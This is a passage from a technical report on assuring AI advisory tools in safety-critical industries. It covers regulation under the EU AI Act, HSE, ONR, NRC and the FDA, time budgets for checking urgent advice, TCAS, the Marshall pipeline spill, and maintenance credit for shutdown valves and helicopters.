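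4. **Is it a safety component?** Article 3 gives two alternatives. Either the component fulfils a safety function, or its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.
5. **Does an exception apply?** Under Article 6(3), a system in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. It must also fit one of four descriptions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects departures from earlier patterns of decision-making, or does preparatory work for an assessment.

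The fourth step is the hardest to apply to advice. An adviser rarely fulfils a safety function, but its malfunction can endanger people, so the second alternative seems to include many advisers. The preamble to the Act suggests a narrower reading, because it describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people, such as those that monitor water pressure. Advice usually protects people indirectly, through whoever acts on it.

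#### A maintenance planner for a gas supplier

Suppose a gas supplier uses AI to schedule work on its compressors, pipes and shutdown valves. If engineers set the longest permitted interval between tests and the software only arranges jobs within those limits, a mistake wastes time and money, so the software is probably not a safety component.

If the software can propose testing a shutdown valve every two years instead of every year, a bad proposal could leave a hidden fault in place for longer. A malfunction in the software therefore arguably endangers people, though only through the valve. The supplier might claim the exception for preparatory work. That claim would be convincing if the software only gathered test records for an engineer who then set the interval. It would be much weaker if the proposed date went into the calendar unless somebody objected, because the software would then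 materially influence the decision.

#### A control-room adviser

Suppose the same company has an adviser that monitors pressure in the network, warns of dangerous changes and recommends which valves to adjust. This closely resembles the preamble's example of monitoring water pressure, so the adviser is probably a safety component. If the adviser only suggested cheaper compressor settings, and independent relief valves protected the pipes, the company could more reasonably argue that a malfunction would endanger nobody.

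The pressure adviser is unlikely to qualify for any of the four exceptions. The exception for detecting departures from earlier patterns applies to patterns in people's decisions, so it does not cover detecting anomalies in pressure readings. Recommending a valve adjustment is more than a narrow procedural task. Most importantly, a tool that materially influences decisions cannot use any of the exceptions, and companies install advisers to influence decisions.

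Whether either tool counts as high-risk can therefore depend on the purpose the supplier intends for it. A supplier could describe its planner as a tool for efficiency and stay outside the high-risk category. But if a gas company then used the planner to postpone safety tests, and this new purpose made it high-risk, the gas company would take on the supplier's obligations under Article 25. The people who write maintenance procedures may not realise that their decisions can have this legal effect.

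#### What follows from the classification

The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, prepare technical documentation, and provide for logging and human oversight. Article 14 names automation bias as a particular concern for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, and requires the supplier to enable those overseeing the system to stay aware of it. This is a modest requirement, because awareness of automation bias does not give an operator an independent way to check a recommendation, such as a second temperature gauge.

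For critical infrastructure, the supplier generally checks its own compliance, without an independent assessor. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no figure. Classifying a pressure adviser as high-risk would therefore produce more documentation but would not settle how many dangerous changes it is allowed to miss. A supplier that believes a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk must document its reasons.

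Under the 2024 text, the requirements for Annex III systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A gas supplier should therefore take its date from the consolidated text in force, not the original. Article 6 also requires the Commission to issue guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. An example close to the supplier's own tool would be more useful than further argument about what "directly" means.

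### Regulators in Britain and the United States

British law resembles Norway's more than the EU's. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 sets objectives without prescribing how to achieve them, so HSE treats it as applying to AI like any other technology. A company must assess the risk of any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, and reduce that risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". This means the company must keep adding measures until further ones would cost grossly more than they are worth. The assessment should include cyber security.

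A British company knows that it must assess its AI adviser, but HSE gives it less help in working out what to examine than Havtil, which goes through the law provision by provision. HSE hopes that AI risk will eventually become familiar enough for companies to manage like any other, and it is contributing to international standards and benchmarks to help bring this about. It is also trying out a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for exploring practical barriers to new safety technology, but this covers construction, not chemical plants.

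The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Britain's nuclear sites, also sets goals and expects operators to justify how they meet them. Its standard licence conditions require operators to control modifications to their plant and, where appropriate, to classify them by safety significance. An operator that installs an advisory system affecting how staff run the plant would need to consider what happens if the advice is wrong, whether or not the software has a SIL.

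In September 2024 ONR and its American and Canadian counterparts published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The three regulators encourage developers to consider both how much autonomy an AI system has and how serious its failure would be. Treating the two separately suits advisory tools, which have little autonomy but whose failure can still be serious. The paper offers principles but sets no test that an advisory tool must pass.

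The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes a sharper distinction in its 2023 strategic plan for AI, which sets out provisional levels of autonomy. Two of them cover advice. At the first, "insight", AI assists people with matters such as optimisation or business processes that do not affect the plant's safety or control. At the second, "collaboration", AI makes recommendations that could affect safety or control, and people check the recommendations and carry them out. At the higher levels, machines make the decisions themselves.

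This scale handles planning better than the usage levels in ISO/IEC's technical report, which could give a crane planner the lowest grade. On the American scale, a plan to move a heavy load over safety equipment belongs at the second level, because a mistake in the plan could damage that equipment. The levels help the Commission anticipate how closely it may need to review a use of AI, but they are not requirements for the operator.

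### Guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance is voluntary and covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. It advises companies to understand the risks of AI, decide whether a particular use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safe measures in place.

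The agencies, which come from cyber security, recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI instead of giving the AI a connection into it. If the AI only receives copies of the readings, an attacker cannot use it as a direct path to the valves. This protects the control system, but a wrong recommendation can still reach the screen and mislead the operator.

The agencies also warn that operators may lose skills or come to depend on AI, and they want people to remain responsible for decisions about safety. They say companies almost certainly should not use language models for safety decisions in operational technology. A company that has a person approve everything a model writes still has to test whether that person catches dangerous errors.

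## Assuring recommendations that must be acted on quickly

A person can catch a dangerous recommendation only if there is time to check it. Markussen and colleagues caution that whether a recommendation is time-critical, meaning that it must be acted on within a limited time, depends heavily on context, including how a company divides tasks and decision-making authority between the system and its operator. They don't set a limit in minutes, and no single limit would suit both a cockpit and a refinery.

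A time budget makes the idea more exact:

time left for checking = time to the danger limit − time to notice − time to act − time for the process to respond

Suppose a reactor will reach its danger limit in 10 minutes and an AI adviser recommends a change to the cooling. The operator takes 2 minutes to notice the recommendation and 1 minute to carry it out, and the reactor takes 4 minutes to respond. That leaves 3 minutes for checking. If an independent check takes 5 minutes, the operator must follow or ignore the recommendation without checking it, so the advice works as a command. The company cannot then claim that the operator's judgement of the advice reduces risk.

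Small changes in the conditions can alter the result. All times in the table are in minutes.

| Situation | Time to danger limit | Noticing, acting and process response | Left for checking | Check takes | Can the operator check first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 7 | 3 | 5 | No |
| A separate gauge next to the adviser's screen | 10 | 7 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Another alarm occupies the operator for 3 minutes | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | No |
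| The operator first cuts the feed, which doubles the time to the limit | 20 | 7 | 13 | 5 | Yes |

Cutting the feed is a holding action, a step that gives the operator more time and can be taken without knowing whether the advice is right. Where a holding action exists, a company can often use it to give people time to check urgent advice. Some operations have none. For example, a crew cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air to check the advice.

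The Turin researchers suggest reserving AI advice for such urgent moments. Advice may well be most useful then, but nobody can check it, so the system would need much stronger assurance than one that people consult without time pressure.

### Collision-avoidance advice in aircraft

Airline pilots have received urgent automated advice since 1990. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) recommends a climb, a descent or a limit on vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. It works independently of air traffic control, and the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves.

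A booklet by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains how TCAS generates its advice. The equipment sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance, altitude and direction. It then estimates the time to the closest approach, called tau:

tau = distance ÷ closing speed

Two aircraft that are 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots have a tau of 25 seconds. TCAS makes a similar calculation for altitude and normally issues an advisory only when both times fall below a threshold. A traffic advisory comes 20 to 48 seconds ahead, depending on altitude, and helps the pilots look for the other aircraft. A resolution advisory, which recommends a manoeuvre, comes 15 to 35 seconds ahead.

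To choose the manoeuvre, TCAS projects the other aircraft's path and models both a climb and a descent. It chooses a direction that doesn't cross the other aircraft's altitude if this gives enough separation, then selects the least disruptive manoeuvre that will work. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units exchange messages so that one crew receives upward advice and the other downward. TCAS keeps recalculating and can strengthen or reverse its advice.

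These calculations assume that the pilot starts to respond within 5 seconds and reaches a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute. For a later, stronger advisory, they assume a response within 2.5 seconds. At 8,000 feet, a resolution advisory comes 25 seconds before the closest approach. A pilot who starts from level flight after 5 seconds will have climbed or descended about 460 feet by then. The system is designed to provide at least 350 feet of separation at that altitude. If the pilot spends another 5 seconds checking, the aircraft will have moved only about 340 feet. This leaves no time to ask by radio whether the advice is right.

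#### Überlingen and the rule on conflicting instructions

In July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend, and moments later their TCAS advised them to climb. They kept descending. The crew of the other aircraft, a cargo plane, descended as their own TCAS advised. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

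Either source of advice might have prevented the accident if both crews had followed it. The danger came from having two authorities and no firmly shared rule about which took priority. Regulators have since made the priority explicit. FAA guidance tells pilots to follow the resolution advisory if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Pilots may depart from the advisory if following it would endanger the flight, or if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. Once a crew reports that it is following an advisory, the controller must not contradict the advisory.

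Engineers also changed the TCAS software, because pilots at Überlingen, and in a near-collision in Japan the year before, had manoeuvred against the advisory on their display. Version 7.1 can reverse its advice in more of these situations, which gives a crew that follows the advice a better chance of avoiding one that doesn't. Designers of any system that gives urgent advice have to plan for some users not following it.

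#### The evidence behind an order to obey

Telling pilots to follow a machine over a controller is reasonable only if there is strong evidence that the machine's advice is reliable. The developers of TCAS ran millions of computer simulations, tested early versions with pilots in simulators and flew prototypes. In 1982, Piedmont Airlines carried a prototype for about 900 hours of scheduled flights with the displays hidden from the pilots, while observers recorded what it would have advised. In 1987, the airline flew an improved version for about 1,200 hours, and the pilots could see and act on its advice. United and Northwest then flew pre-production units for about another 4,500 hours.

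MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes stress tests intended to expose the limits of the collision-avoidance logic. Manufacturers must also build the equipment to a technical standard, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II)* (2017) gives guidance on getting approval to install it. Regulators thus certify TCAS much as they would equipment that acts on its own, although it is nominally advisory.

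The safety studies predicted that TCAS would cause some critical near-collisions but reduce the total to less than a tenth of what it would be without the system. A comparable figure for a drilling adviser would be more useful than the adviser's accuracy, because it would reflect both the accidents that the advice prevents and those it causes.

TCAS also has a much easier task than most industrial advisers. It works from a few measured quantities, follows rules that people wrote, and recommends only vertical manoeuvres. A kick adviser has to interpret many signals from rock nobody can see, and its model may have learned from very few real kicks. TCAS shows how much evidence can justify telling operators to obey an adviser, but the developer of a learned model may not be able to produce the same evidence.

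### The pipeline leak at Marshall

Pipeline control-room operators usually interpret a leak alarm before they act on it. Leak-detection software compares the oil entering a pipeline with the oil leaving it, allowing for changes in pressure, and raises an alarm if too much is missing. This software is older and simpler than machine learning, but its operators face the same choice of whether to trust a warning or explain it away.

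On 25 July 2010, an Enbridge oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, in the last stage of a planned shutdown. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the operator in the Edmonton control room received at least eleven alarms within about five minutes, including a severe leak alarm. An analyst who supported the leak-detection software attributed the leak alarm to column separation, a bubble of vapour in the pipe that, like a leak, upsets the balance of oil. The alarm soon cleared because the shutdown had stopped the flow, and the operators took this to mean that nothing was wrong.

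The pipeline stood idle for ten hours, as planned. That evening, residents began reporting a strong smell of gas or oil to emergency services, but firefighters could not find the source. In Edmonton, the outgoing shift did not tell the new shift's lead or operator about the leak alarm.

The new shift restarted the line at 4:04 a.m., and the leak alarm returned within minutes. The analyst on duty again blamed column separation, then realised that the software's settings did not account for closed valves at another pumping station. Enbridge's procedures required the operator to shut the line down if the column had not recovered within 10 minutes. A shift lead and the analyst told the operator to keep pumping, and another shift lead consulted a draft procedure that allowed more time.

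Oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the receiving terminal had taken in only 71,062 gallons since the restart. The operator told a colleague that the line had either drained during the shutdown "or else I'm leaking." After about an hour the shift lead ordered a shutdown. A supervisor then suggested trying again, and the analyst called the alarm false. The second attempt lasted about half an hour.

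More than 17 hours after the rupture, a worker from a local gas company called to report oil in a creek. The control room closed the nearest valves about a minute later. By then, about 843,000 gallons had escaped, 81% of it during the two restarts. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil. By October 2011, Enbridge estimated that its clean-up would cost $767 million.

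The control room first had ten hours, with no oil moving, in which somebody could have inspected the line. Its decisions became urgent only when the pumps started, because each extra minute then sent about 6,600 gallons into a pipe that might be broken. The 10-minute rule was a sensible time limit for that situation. If the control room had followed it, the two restarts would have pumped in about 132,000 gallons at the rate the operator reported, instead of 683,000.

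The operators had some reason to doubt the alarms. In Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, the pipeline safety expert Richard Kuprewicz says that 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false. The line had also had three column separations in the previous year. But column separation usually occurs where the elevation changes, and the land around Marshall is fairly flat. It was still a plausible, harmless explanation, but the staff never made an independent check that could have ruled it out.

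#### The rules for leak-detection software now

Leak-detection software has its own standard. US federal rules require pipeline operators to follow API 1130, a recommended practice from the American Petroleum Institute, when they operate, maintain and test this software and train its users. API 1130 was already in use at the time of the spill.

Federal control-room rules, which pipeline operators had to implement after the Marshall spill, cover alarm management, fatigue, training and the information controllers exchange at shift changes. They also require team training for controllers and the colleagues who help them make operational decisions. That requirement is highly relevant to Marshall, where the controller suspected a leak but deferred to an analyst and two shift leads.

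These rules go further than anything that applies to a kick adviser, but API 1130 doesn't specify the smallest leak that every system must detect or a maximum rate of false alarms. A pipeline company could follow it and still have operators who have learned that most leak alarms are false.

### The FDA's version of the distinction

Under US medical law, whether software needs regulation depends partly on how much time is available to check its recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software for health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The last is that the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

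The current guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), states that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet this criterion because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendations. Such software therefore remains a medical device under FDA oversight, even if a doctor makes the final decision. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows developers how the FDA interprets the law.

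Several of the FDA's examples pair two similar tools that differ mainly in urgency.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements | FDA intends to regulate as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
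| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

The 24-hour example shows that the FDA's idea of urgency is broader than the time budget, because a doctor with 24 hours could often spend an hour reviewing a prediction and still act in time. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), also a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA now considers urgency under two of the criteria, including the one on whether the software supports a professional's judgement or directs it.

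The FDA also states that automation bias increases in urgent situations because users cannot adequately consider other information. This is plausible, but in the small pathology experiment, time pressure made errors from automation bias larger without making them more frequent.

A company running a chemical plant could adopt the FDA's reasoning without drawing the line in exactly the same place. If operators have time to check a recommendation, assurance can rely partly on that check; otherwise, the company needs evidence about the advice itself. But the company should be stricter than the FDA about what counts as a check. The FDA wants software to show its inputs, methods and supporting studies, which helps a doctor judge whether a recommendation suits the patient. A plant operator also needs a separate measurement, because the operator can't tell from the adviser's own inputs that a sensor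 has drifted.

### Proposals for urgent AI advice

For time-critical work, Markussen and colleagues suggest that a display should show a few essential parameters, use visual or audible cues and describe the suggested action concisely. This saves time, but designers must decide in advance which parameters are essential. If they choose the readings that the adviser relies on most, the display will tend to confirm the advice even when it is wrong. It is better to show the readings that would most quickly contradict wrong advice, preferably from a sensor the adviser doesn't use. At Marshall, the display would have shown the volume pumped in next to the volume received. The staff knew both figures but explained the difference as oil refilling the pipe, so the display would also have needed a limit at which the operator had to stop.

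Short wording can be dangerously vague. Version 7.0 of TCAS used the spoken advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant to climb or descend more slowly. It didn't state a direction, as the previous version's "Reduce climb" and "Reduce descent" had, and some pilots increased their vertical speed instead. Flight Safety Foundation's *Separation Anxiety* (2009) reports that this type of advisory made up nearly two-thirds of all resolution advisories in European airspace. Version 7.1 replaced it with "Level off, level off". Leveling off is sometimes a bigger change than the situation requires, but the instruction is clear. "Adjust mud weight" would be just as poor an instruction for a driller, because lightening the drilling fluid during a kick could make the kick worse.

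Markussen and colleagues also want systems to detect their own faults and increased uncertainty, and to warn operators when the information may be wrong. TCAS does part of this by checking many of its inputs, announcing failures and disabling functions if necessary. Such checks work well for missing or impossible readings but may miss a sensor that has drifted to a believable value. A check for situations outside the training data can also go off just when the operator most needs help, since major accidents are rare and unfamiliar. At Marshall, the analyst knew that the leak software was unreliable during column separation and used this as a reason to dismiss a true alarm. A warning about degraded input therefore has to come with an instruction, such as stopping the operation until somebody has made an independent check.

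Another option is to restrict the adviser to responses that engineers have already validated. TCAS works this way, with a short list of advisories. Engineers can test ten fixed responses in thousands of simulated situations, which they could not do for every sentence a language model might write. But a fixed list may not contain the right response, and a response that is safe in most situations may be harmful in others. Closing in a well is the usual response to a kick, for example, but in a shallow well the trapped pressure can fracture the rock and let gas escape around the well. The adviser would need a separate rule that blocks this response where it would be harmful, and a way to tell the driller that no validated response fits.

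These measures don't show whether people will respond correctly in the time available, so a company also has to test the crew and the tool together. Piedmont's two trials are a good model. A company could first run its adviser out of the crew's sight and compare the advice with what happened, then let crews use it under supervision. In simulator tests, the company should time each step of the budget and plan for slow responses. For example, if checks take 2.5 minutes on average but one crew in five needs 4, a 3-minute allowance is too short for those crews.

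The main objection to relying on these tests is that crews behave differently in service. Despite earlier simulations and trial flights, pilots' wrong-way responses to "Adjust vertical speed" were discovered only after airlines began using version 7.0. Joint tests are necessary, but a company also has to record how people respond to real advice and be ready to change the tool.

Activating barriers automatically avoids the shortage of time. If the reactor in the time budget has a trip with its own temperature sensor, the operator's inability to check the advice matters much less. The obstacle is false alarms. If 99 in 100 leak alarms really are false, an automatic shutdown triggered directly by them would stop the pipeline 99 times for every real leak, and the company would soon be under pressure to disable it. A delayed shutdown would be more practical, such as one that stops the pumps if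 a leak alarm lasts 10 minutes and prevents a restart until somebody has inspected the line. Operations with no safe shutdown would need automation that starts an independent control function instead, which is harder to design and test.

### Applying the proposals to a control room and a rig

In the chemical plant from the worked example, urgent advice on the reactor's feed rate needs clear wording and a separate temperature reading, but the automatic trip provides most of the protection. The tank transfers have no trip that can detect a wrong destination. An operator can usually pause a transfer, so the plant should require a check of both tanks' contents before anyone follows the adviser's recommendation to start one. If the adviser labels a transfer too urgent to check, the operator should be free to refuse it.

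A kick adviser leaves the crew less time. Suppose, again for illustration, that the crew has 8 minutes before the inflow becomes hard to control. Noticing the warning takes 1 minute and closing the well takes 2, which leaves 5 to check the warning. If a flow check, in which the driller stops the pumps and watches whether the well keeps flowing, takes 10 minutes, the crew cannot finish it in time. The adviser should then recommend stopping the pumps and closing the well, unless the well is unsafe to close. The crew can investigate afterwards, using pressure readings from the closed well. Responding to a false warning wastes rig time, but a delayed response to a real kick could lead to a blowout.

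An adviser needs much stronger evidence to reassure a driller than to warn one. Some rock takes in drilling fluid while the pumps are running and returns it when they stop. Drillers call this ballooning, and it can look much like a kick. If an adviser labels a real kick as ballooning, it gives the driller the same kind of harmless explanation that misled the control room at Marshall. A company could reasonably let a learned model raise an early warning, but it should not let the model cancel an alarm from an independent flow sensor or advise the crew to keep drilling despite the alarm.

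This arrangement will produce more false warnings, and crews may begin to hesitate. The company can detect this by recording the time between each warning and the driller's first action. If crews took 1 minute to react in January and take 4 by June, they have used up most of the time the budget allowed for checking. The company should then reduce the false warnings or automate the response before a real kick occurs.

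## Assuring maintenance recommendations

A driller may have only 5 minutes to check a kick warning, but a maintenance planner often has weeks to check a recommended date for replacing a bearing. In that time the planner can order another measurement, ask a specialist or have somebody open the machine. The planner also learns about mistakes much more slowly. A crew soon finds out if its driller has dismissed a real kick, but the mistake of postponing a shutdown valve's test may go unnoticed for years.

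### From sensor data to a date

*Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation* (Meissner, Pohya and colleagues, 2025) describes a sequence of steps that would suit a compressor on a platform as well as an aircraft. Software filters the sensor signals and extracts features, such as the strength of the vibration at the frequency a damaged bearing would produce. It compares these features with limits and, if one exceeds its limit, identifies the likely fault. A further model estimates the remaining useful life, the time until the part can no longer do its job. The tool then weighs this estimate against production plans and spare parts, and recommends a date for maintenance.

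Suppose a bearing vibrates at 4 millimetres a second, the vibration is rising by 0.5 a month, and the engineers' limit is 7. At that rate, the vibration will reach the limit in six months, so the tool recommends replacing the bearing in month four, during a planned shutdown. But wear often accelerates. If the vibration rises by 1 a month from now on, it will reach the limit in three months, before the shutdown.

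#### Missed faults

A vibration sensor on a bearing will not detect a leaking seal, however good the model is. Overall accuracy can also hide missed faults. If 10 machines out of 1,000 are about to fail, a tool that never gives a warning is 99% accurate but misses all 10 failures. Meissner and colleagues note that a predicted failure date that is too early mostly costs money, while one that falls after the actual failure may be catastrophic.

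#### Few failures to learn from

Engineers can make up for some of the shortage of failure records by deliberately damaging parts on a test rig, but they need to interpret the results carefully. In its guidance on vibration monitoring for large helicopters, *CS-29 Amendment 12* (2024) from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that artificial damage and harsh test conditions can significantly change the vibration. A test that shows how fast a crack grows may therefore be a poor test of whether the monitoring would detect one.

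#### Drift

A sensor can work loose or lose sensitivity, which may hide the increase that the tool is meant to detect. The machine's normal state can also change, for example after an overhaul with bearings from another manufacturer or when a fall in production alters the load. The model is then comparing the machine with an outdated baseline. Automatic updates to the baseline solve this problem, but they may gradually cause the model to treat slow wear as normal.

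#### Parts that never get the chance to fail

Suppose a tool recommends replacing 20 bearings, the crew replaces them all, and none fails. The replacements may have prevented 20 breakdowns, or all 20 bearings may have been healthy, and the maintenance log would look the same in both cases. If the company records every replacement as a correct prediction and retrains the model on those records, it will be training the model on its own unverified predictions.

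EASA suggests inspecting removed parts to check that alerts matched their actual condition. This is only a partial check, because an inspection can show that a bearing was damaged but not whether it would have lasted another month or another year. Meissner and colleagues explain that nobody can measure the accuracy of a remaining-life prediction until the part reaches the end of its life. Before then, engineers can only check whether successive predictions are stable and precise, and stable, precise predictions can still be wrong.

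### Extra work and postponed work

The consequences of these errors depend on how the company uses the advice. If the tool only prompts extra inspections and all the required ones continue, a missed fault leaves the plant about as safe as it was without the tool. If the company postpones a required inspection because the tool hasn't flagged a fault, there is one less chance to find a fault the tool missed. Similarly, Markussen and colleagues consider wrong predictions about offshore drilling equipment particularly critical if the AI also sets the maintenance intervals.

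EASA's guidance distinguishes monitoring used for a maintenance credit from monitoring that is not. A maintenance credit is permission to replace or postpone a required inspection, test or part replacement based on monitoring data, and it requires much more evidence than monitoring without one. EASA calls monitoring "no hazard/no credit" if other measures already deal adequately with the failure. The documentation for such a system must state that it provides no safety benefit and may not replace any required maintenance, even partly.

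One commenter told EASA that the required statement "promotes a falsity", since extra data can prompt maintenance before a potentially catastrophic failure. The commenter is probably right about the benefit, but the statement is still useful because a company that believed in the benefit might relax its inspections without asking for a credit.

Unnecessary maintenance can also cause harm. Meissner and colleagues cite research which found that faulty installation is the most common type of maintenance error in aviation, and every unnecessary replacement is another chance to install a part incorrectly. A tool with many false alarms could therefore make a machine less reliable, even if the company never postpones maintenance.

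### What a longer test interval does to a shutdown valve

Postponing the test of a shutdown valve raises the valve's average probability of failure on demand. Suppose dangerous hidden failures arise at a constant rate λ of 0.000001 per hour, or about one in 114 years, and each test finds and repairs all of them. A hidden failure then lasts, on average, for half the test interval τ, so the average probability of failure on demand is about λτ/2.

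| Test interval | Average probability of failure on demand | In the SIL 2 range (0.001 to 0.01)? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (8,760 hours) | 0.0044 | Yes |
| 2 years | 0.0088 | Yes |
| 3 years | 0.0131 | No |

If the pressure becomes dangerous once every ten years, yearly testing gives one accident in about 2,300 years and three-yearly testing one in about 760 years. These figures are based on averages, but the probability that the valve has failed rises steadily between tests and reaches about 0.026 just before a three-yearly test.

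Monitoring can compensate if it promptly reveals a fraction c of the dangerous failures. Only the rest then stay hidden until the next test:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ (1 − c) × λτ/2

Keeping the one-year figure with a three-year interval requires 1 − c to be no more than one third, so c must be at least 2/3. A company that wanted only to stay within SIL 2 would need a c of about 0.24, but the valve would be more than twice as likely to fail as before.

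#### How much evidence the claim needs

If the true value of c were only 2/3, the monitoring would detect eight failures in a row with probability (2/3)⁸, or about 0.04. Eight failures, all detected, are therefore enough to show with 95% confidence that c is at least 2/3, but seven are not. If the monitoring misses one failure, the company needs 13 in total to show the same.

At this failure rate, eight failures take about 900 device-years to accumulate, so a company with 100 such valves would wait about nine years. It would also need independent tests to find the failures that the monitoring missed, and it would have to keep running those tests as often as before to get prompt evidence for reducing their frequency.

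#### What the calculation assumes

The formula applies to a single device with a constant failure rate and a small λτ. A valve that wears out will fail more often towards the end of a long interval, so the formula may understate the effect of extending the interval. The figures also leave out the sensors and logic that signal the valve to close.

The assumption that the yearly test finds every failure matters a great deal. If the test misses a tenth of the failures, and these stay hidden until an overhaul after 15 years, the valve's average probability of failure on demand is about 0.0105, which is too high for SIL 2 even if the test interval is not extended.

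The repair also has to be prompt. If monitoring detects two thirds of the failures but a spare part takes three months to arrive, the wait adds about 0.0015 to the average, which is a third of the one-year figure. A company that knows the valve has failed can at least take other precautions while it waits.

The eight failures must also resemble those the valve will have in future. A valve may stick open, or it may close and still leak. If 40% of the dangerous failures are leaks and the monitoring can detect only sticking, c cannot exceed 0.6, however good the algorithm is. If all eight failures were cases of sticking and the monitoring detected every one, the estimate of c would be much too high.

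A standby valve is also difficult to monitor. A compressor vibrates all day, which gives the software plenty to analyse, but a valve that sits open for a year produces little evidence of whether it would move.

### Maintenance credit for helicopters

Helicopters have some of the most developed rules for maintenance credit, because a single broken gear or shaft in the rotor drive can cause a crash. A health and usage monitoring system records vibration from these parts and how the crew flies. The FAA's guidance on such systems is in section MG 15 of Advisory Circular 29-2C, *Certification of Transport Category Rotorcraft* (2008), which is still active.

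The guidance covers installation, validation of the credit, and instructions for keeping the system working in service. According to *Regulatory Aspects for Health Management in Aviation*, a presentation on these rules, validation includes evidence that the algorithms and acceptance limits are effective. Meissner and colleagues write that an applicant must describe the use, understand the physics of the fault, define how to validate the monitoring, and plan a controlled introduction into service. If ordinary office computers process the data, the applicant needs an independent check, such as a physical inspection or a second, dissimilar computer. After enough good experience, the operator may drop this check with the regulator's approval. The guidance excludes functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

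#### Credit based on how a helicopter flies

Some maintenance credits depend on how an aircraft is used rather than on its vibration. *Results of Health and Usage Monitoring System Fleet Data Analysis* (Zion, Chandler and White, 2016), a study for the FAA, examines data from the US Army's UH-60M helicopters. The Army retires parts prone to metal fatigue after a fixed number of flight hours, which it calculates by assuming a severe mix of manoeuvres. Most parts undergo less stress than this and could fly for longer. Some undergo more and should be replaced sooner, so the same data can justify either postponing a replacement or bringing it forward.

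The severe assumption about flying also provides a safety margin. Zion and colleagues describe the Army's target as "six nines" of reliability, or roughly one failure in a million. One nine comes from the assumed flying, two from cautious estimates of the strain in each manoeuvre, and three from cautious use of fatigue tests. A rough calculation multiplies the corresponding probabilities, 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001, to get one in a million. If engineers assumed average flying instead, about half of all flying would be harsher than assumed, and the chance of failure would rise to 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.001, or five in a million. Zion and colleagues therefore use a method that keeps the nine from the severe assumption when they replace that assumption with measured flying.

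Industrial companies could easily make the same mistake by treating a pump's service interval as wasteful because most pumps last much longer. The interval may protect the few that don't.

#### EASA's newer rules

EASA no longer recognises MG 15 for certifying vibration monitoring. Its 2024 guidance allows maintenance credit even where the failure could be catastrophic, and is much more specific than MG 15 about the evidence required.

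Under the first requirement, once damage becomes clearly detectable, the part must remain safe for at least three times the longest interval between data reviews. If staff review the data every 15 flight hours, the part must last at least another 45, which gives them three chances to detect the damage. If each review had an independent 90% chance of raising an alert, all three would miss the damage only once in a thousand cases. But the chances may not be independent, because a crack that produces no unusual vibration at the first review may produce none at the third. EASA therefore also asks the applicant to consider the type of damage hardest to detect.

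The applicant needs direct evidence of how the damage progresses and how reliably the monitoring detects it. Each question usually requires two to seven separate tests or well-documented cases from service. The number rises with the severity of the failure and the complexity of the monitoring, and falls if the applicant demonstrates wider margins or keeps an independent inspection.

Seven successes out of seven would show with 95% confidence only that the monitoring detects at least 65% of such faults. EASA expects the tests to establish the physics of the damage rather than serve as a statistical sample, and it relies on harsh test conditions and safety factors to cover what the tests leave out. This is reasonable for a gear whose cracks produce a well-understood vibration, but it would be much less so for a model that finds a pattern no engineer can explain in 40 sensor readings.

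An independent inspection also eases the requirements for the monitoring equipment and software. If the failure would be catastrophic and nothing else reduces the reliance on monitoring, EASA's target is at most one dangerous fault in the monitoring system per billion flight hours. If there is one adequate chance to find the damage by other means, the target is relaxed to one per ten million.

EASA recommends a controlled introduction after approval, with at least eight helicopters, two operators, two years and 5,000 flight hours. This is a good test of data collection, false alarms and whether mechanics can follow the instructions, but a weak test of detection. EASA classes the early damage that precedes a hazardous failure as unlikely if it occurs no more than once in 10,000 flight hours, and at that rate a 5,000-hour trial would include half a case on average. The operator can normally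 start using the credit before the trial ends, so most of the evidence on detection has to exist beforehand.

#### When the alerts come from a learned model

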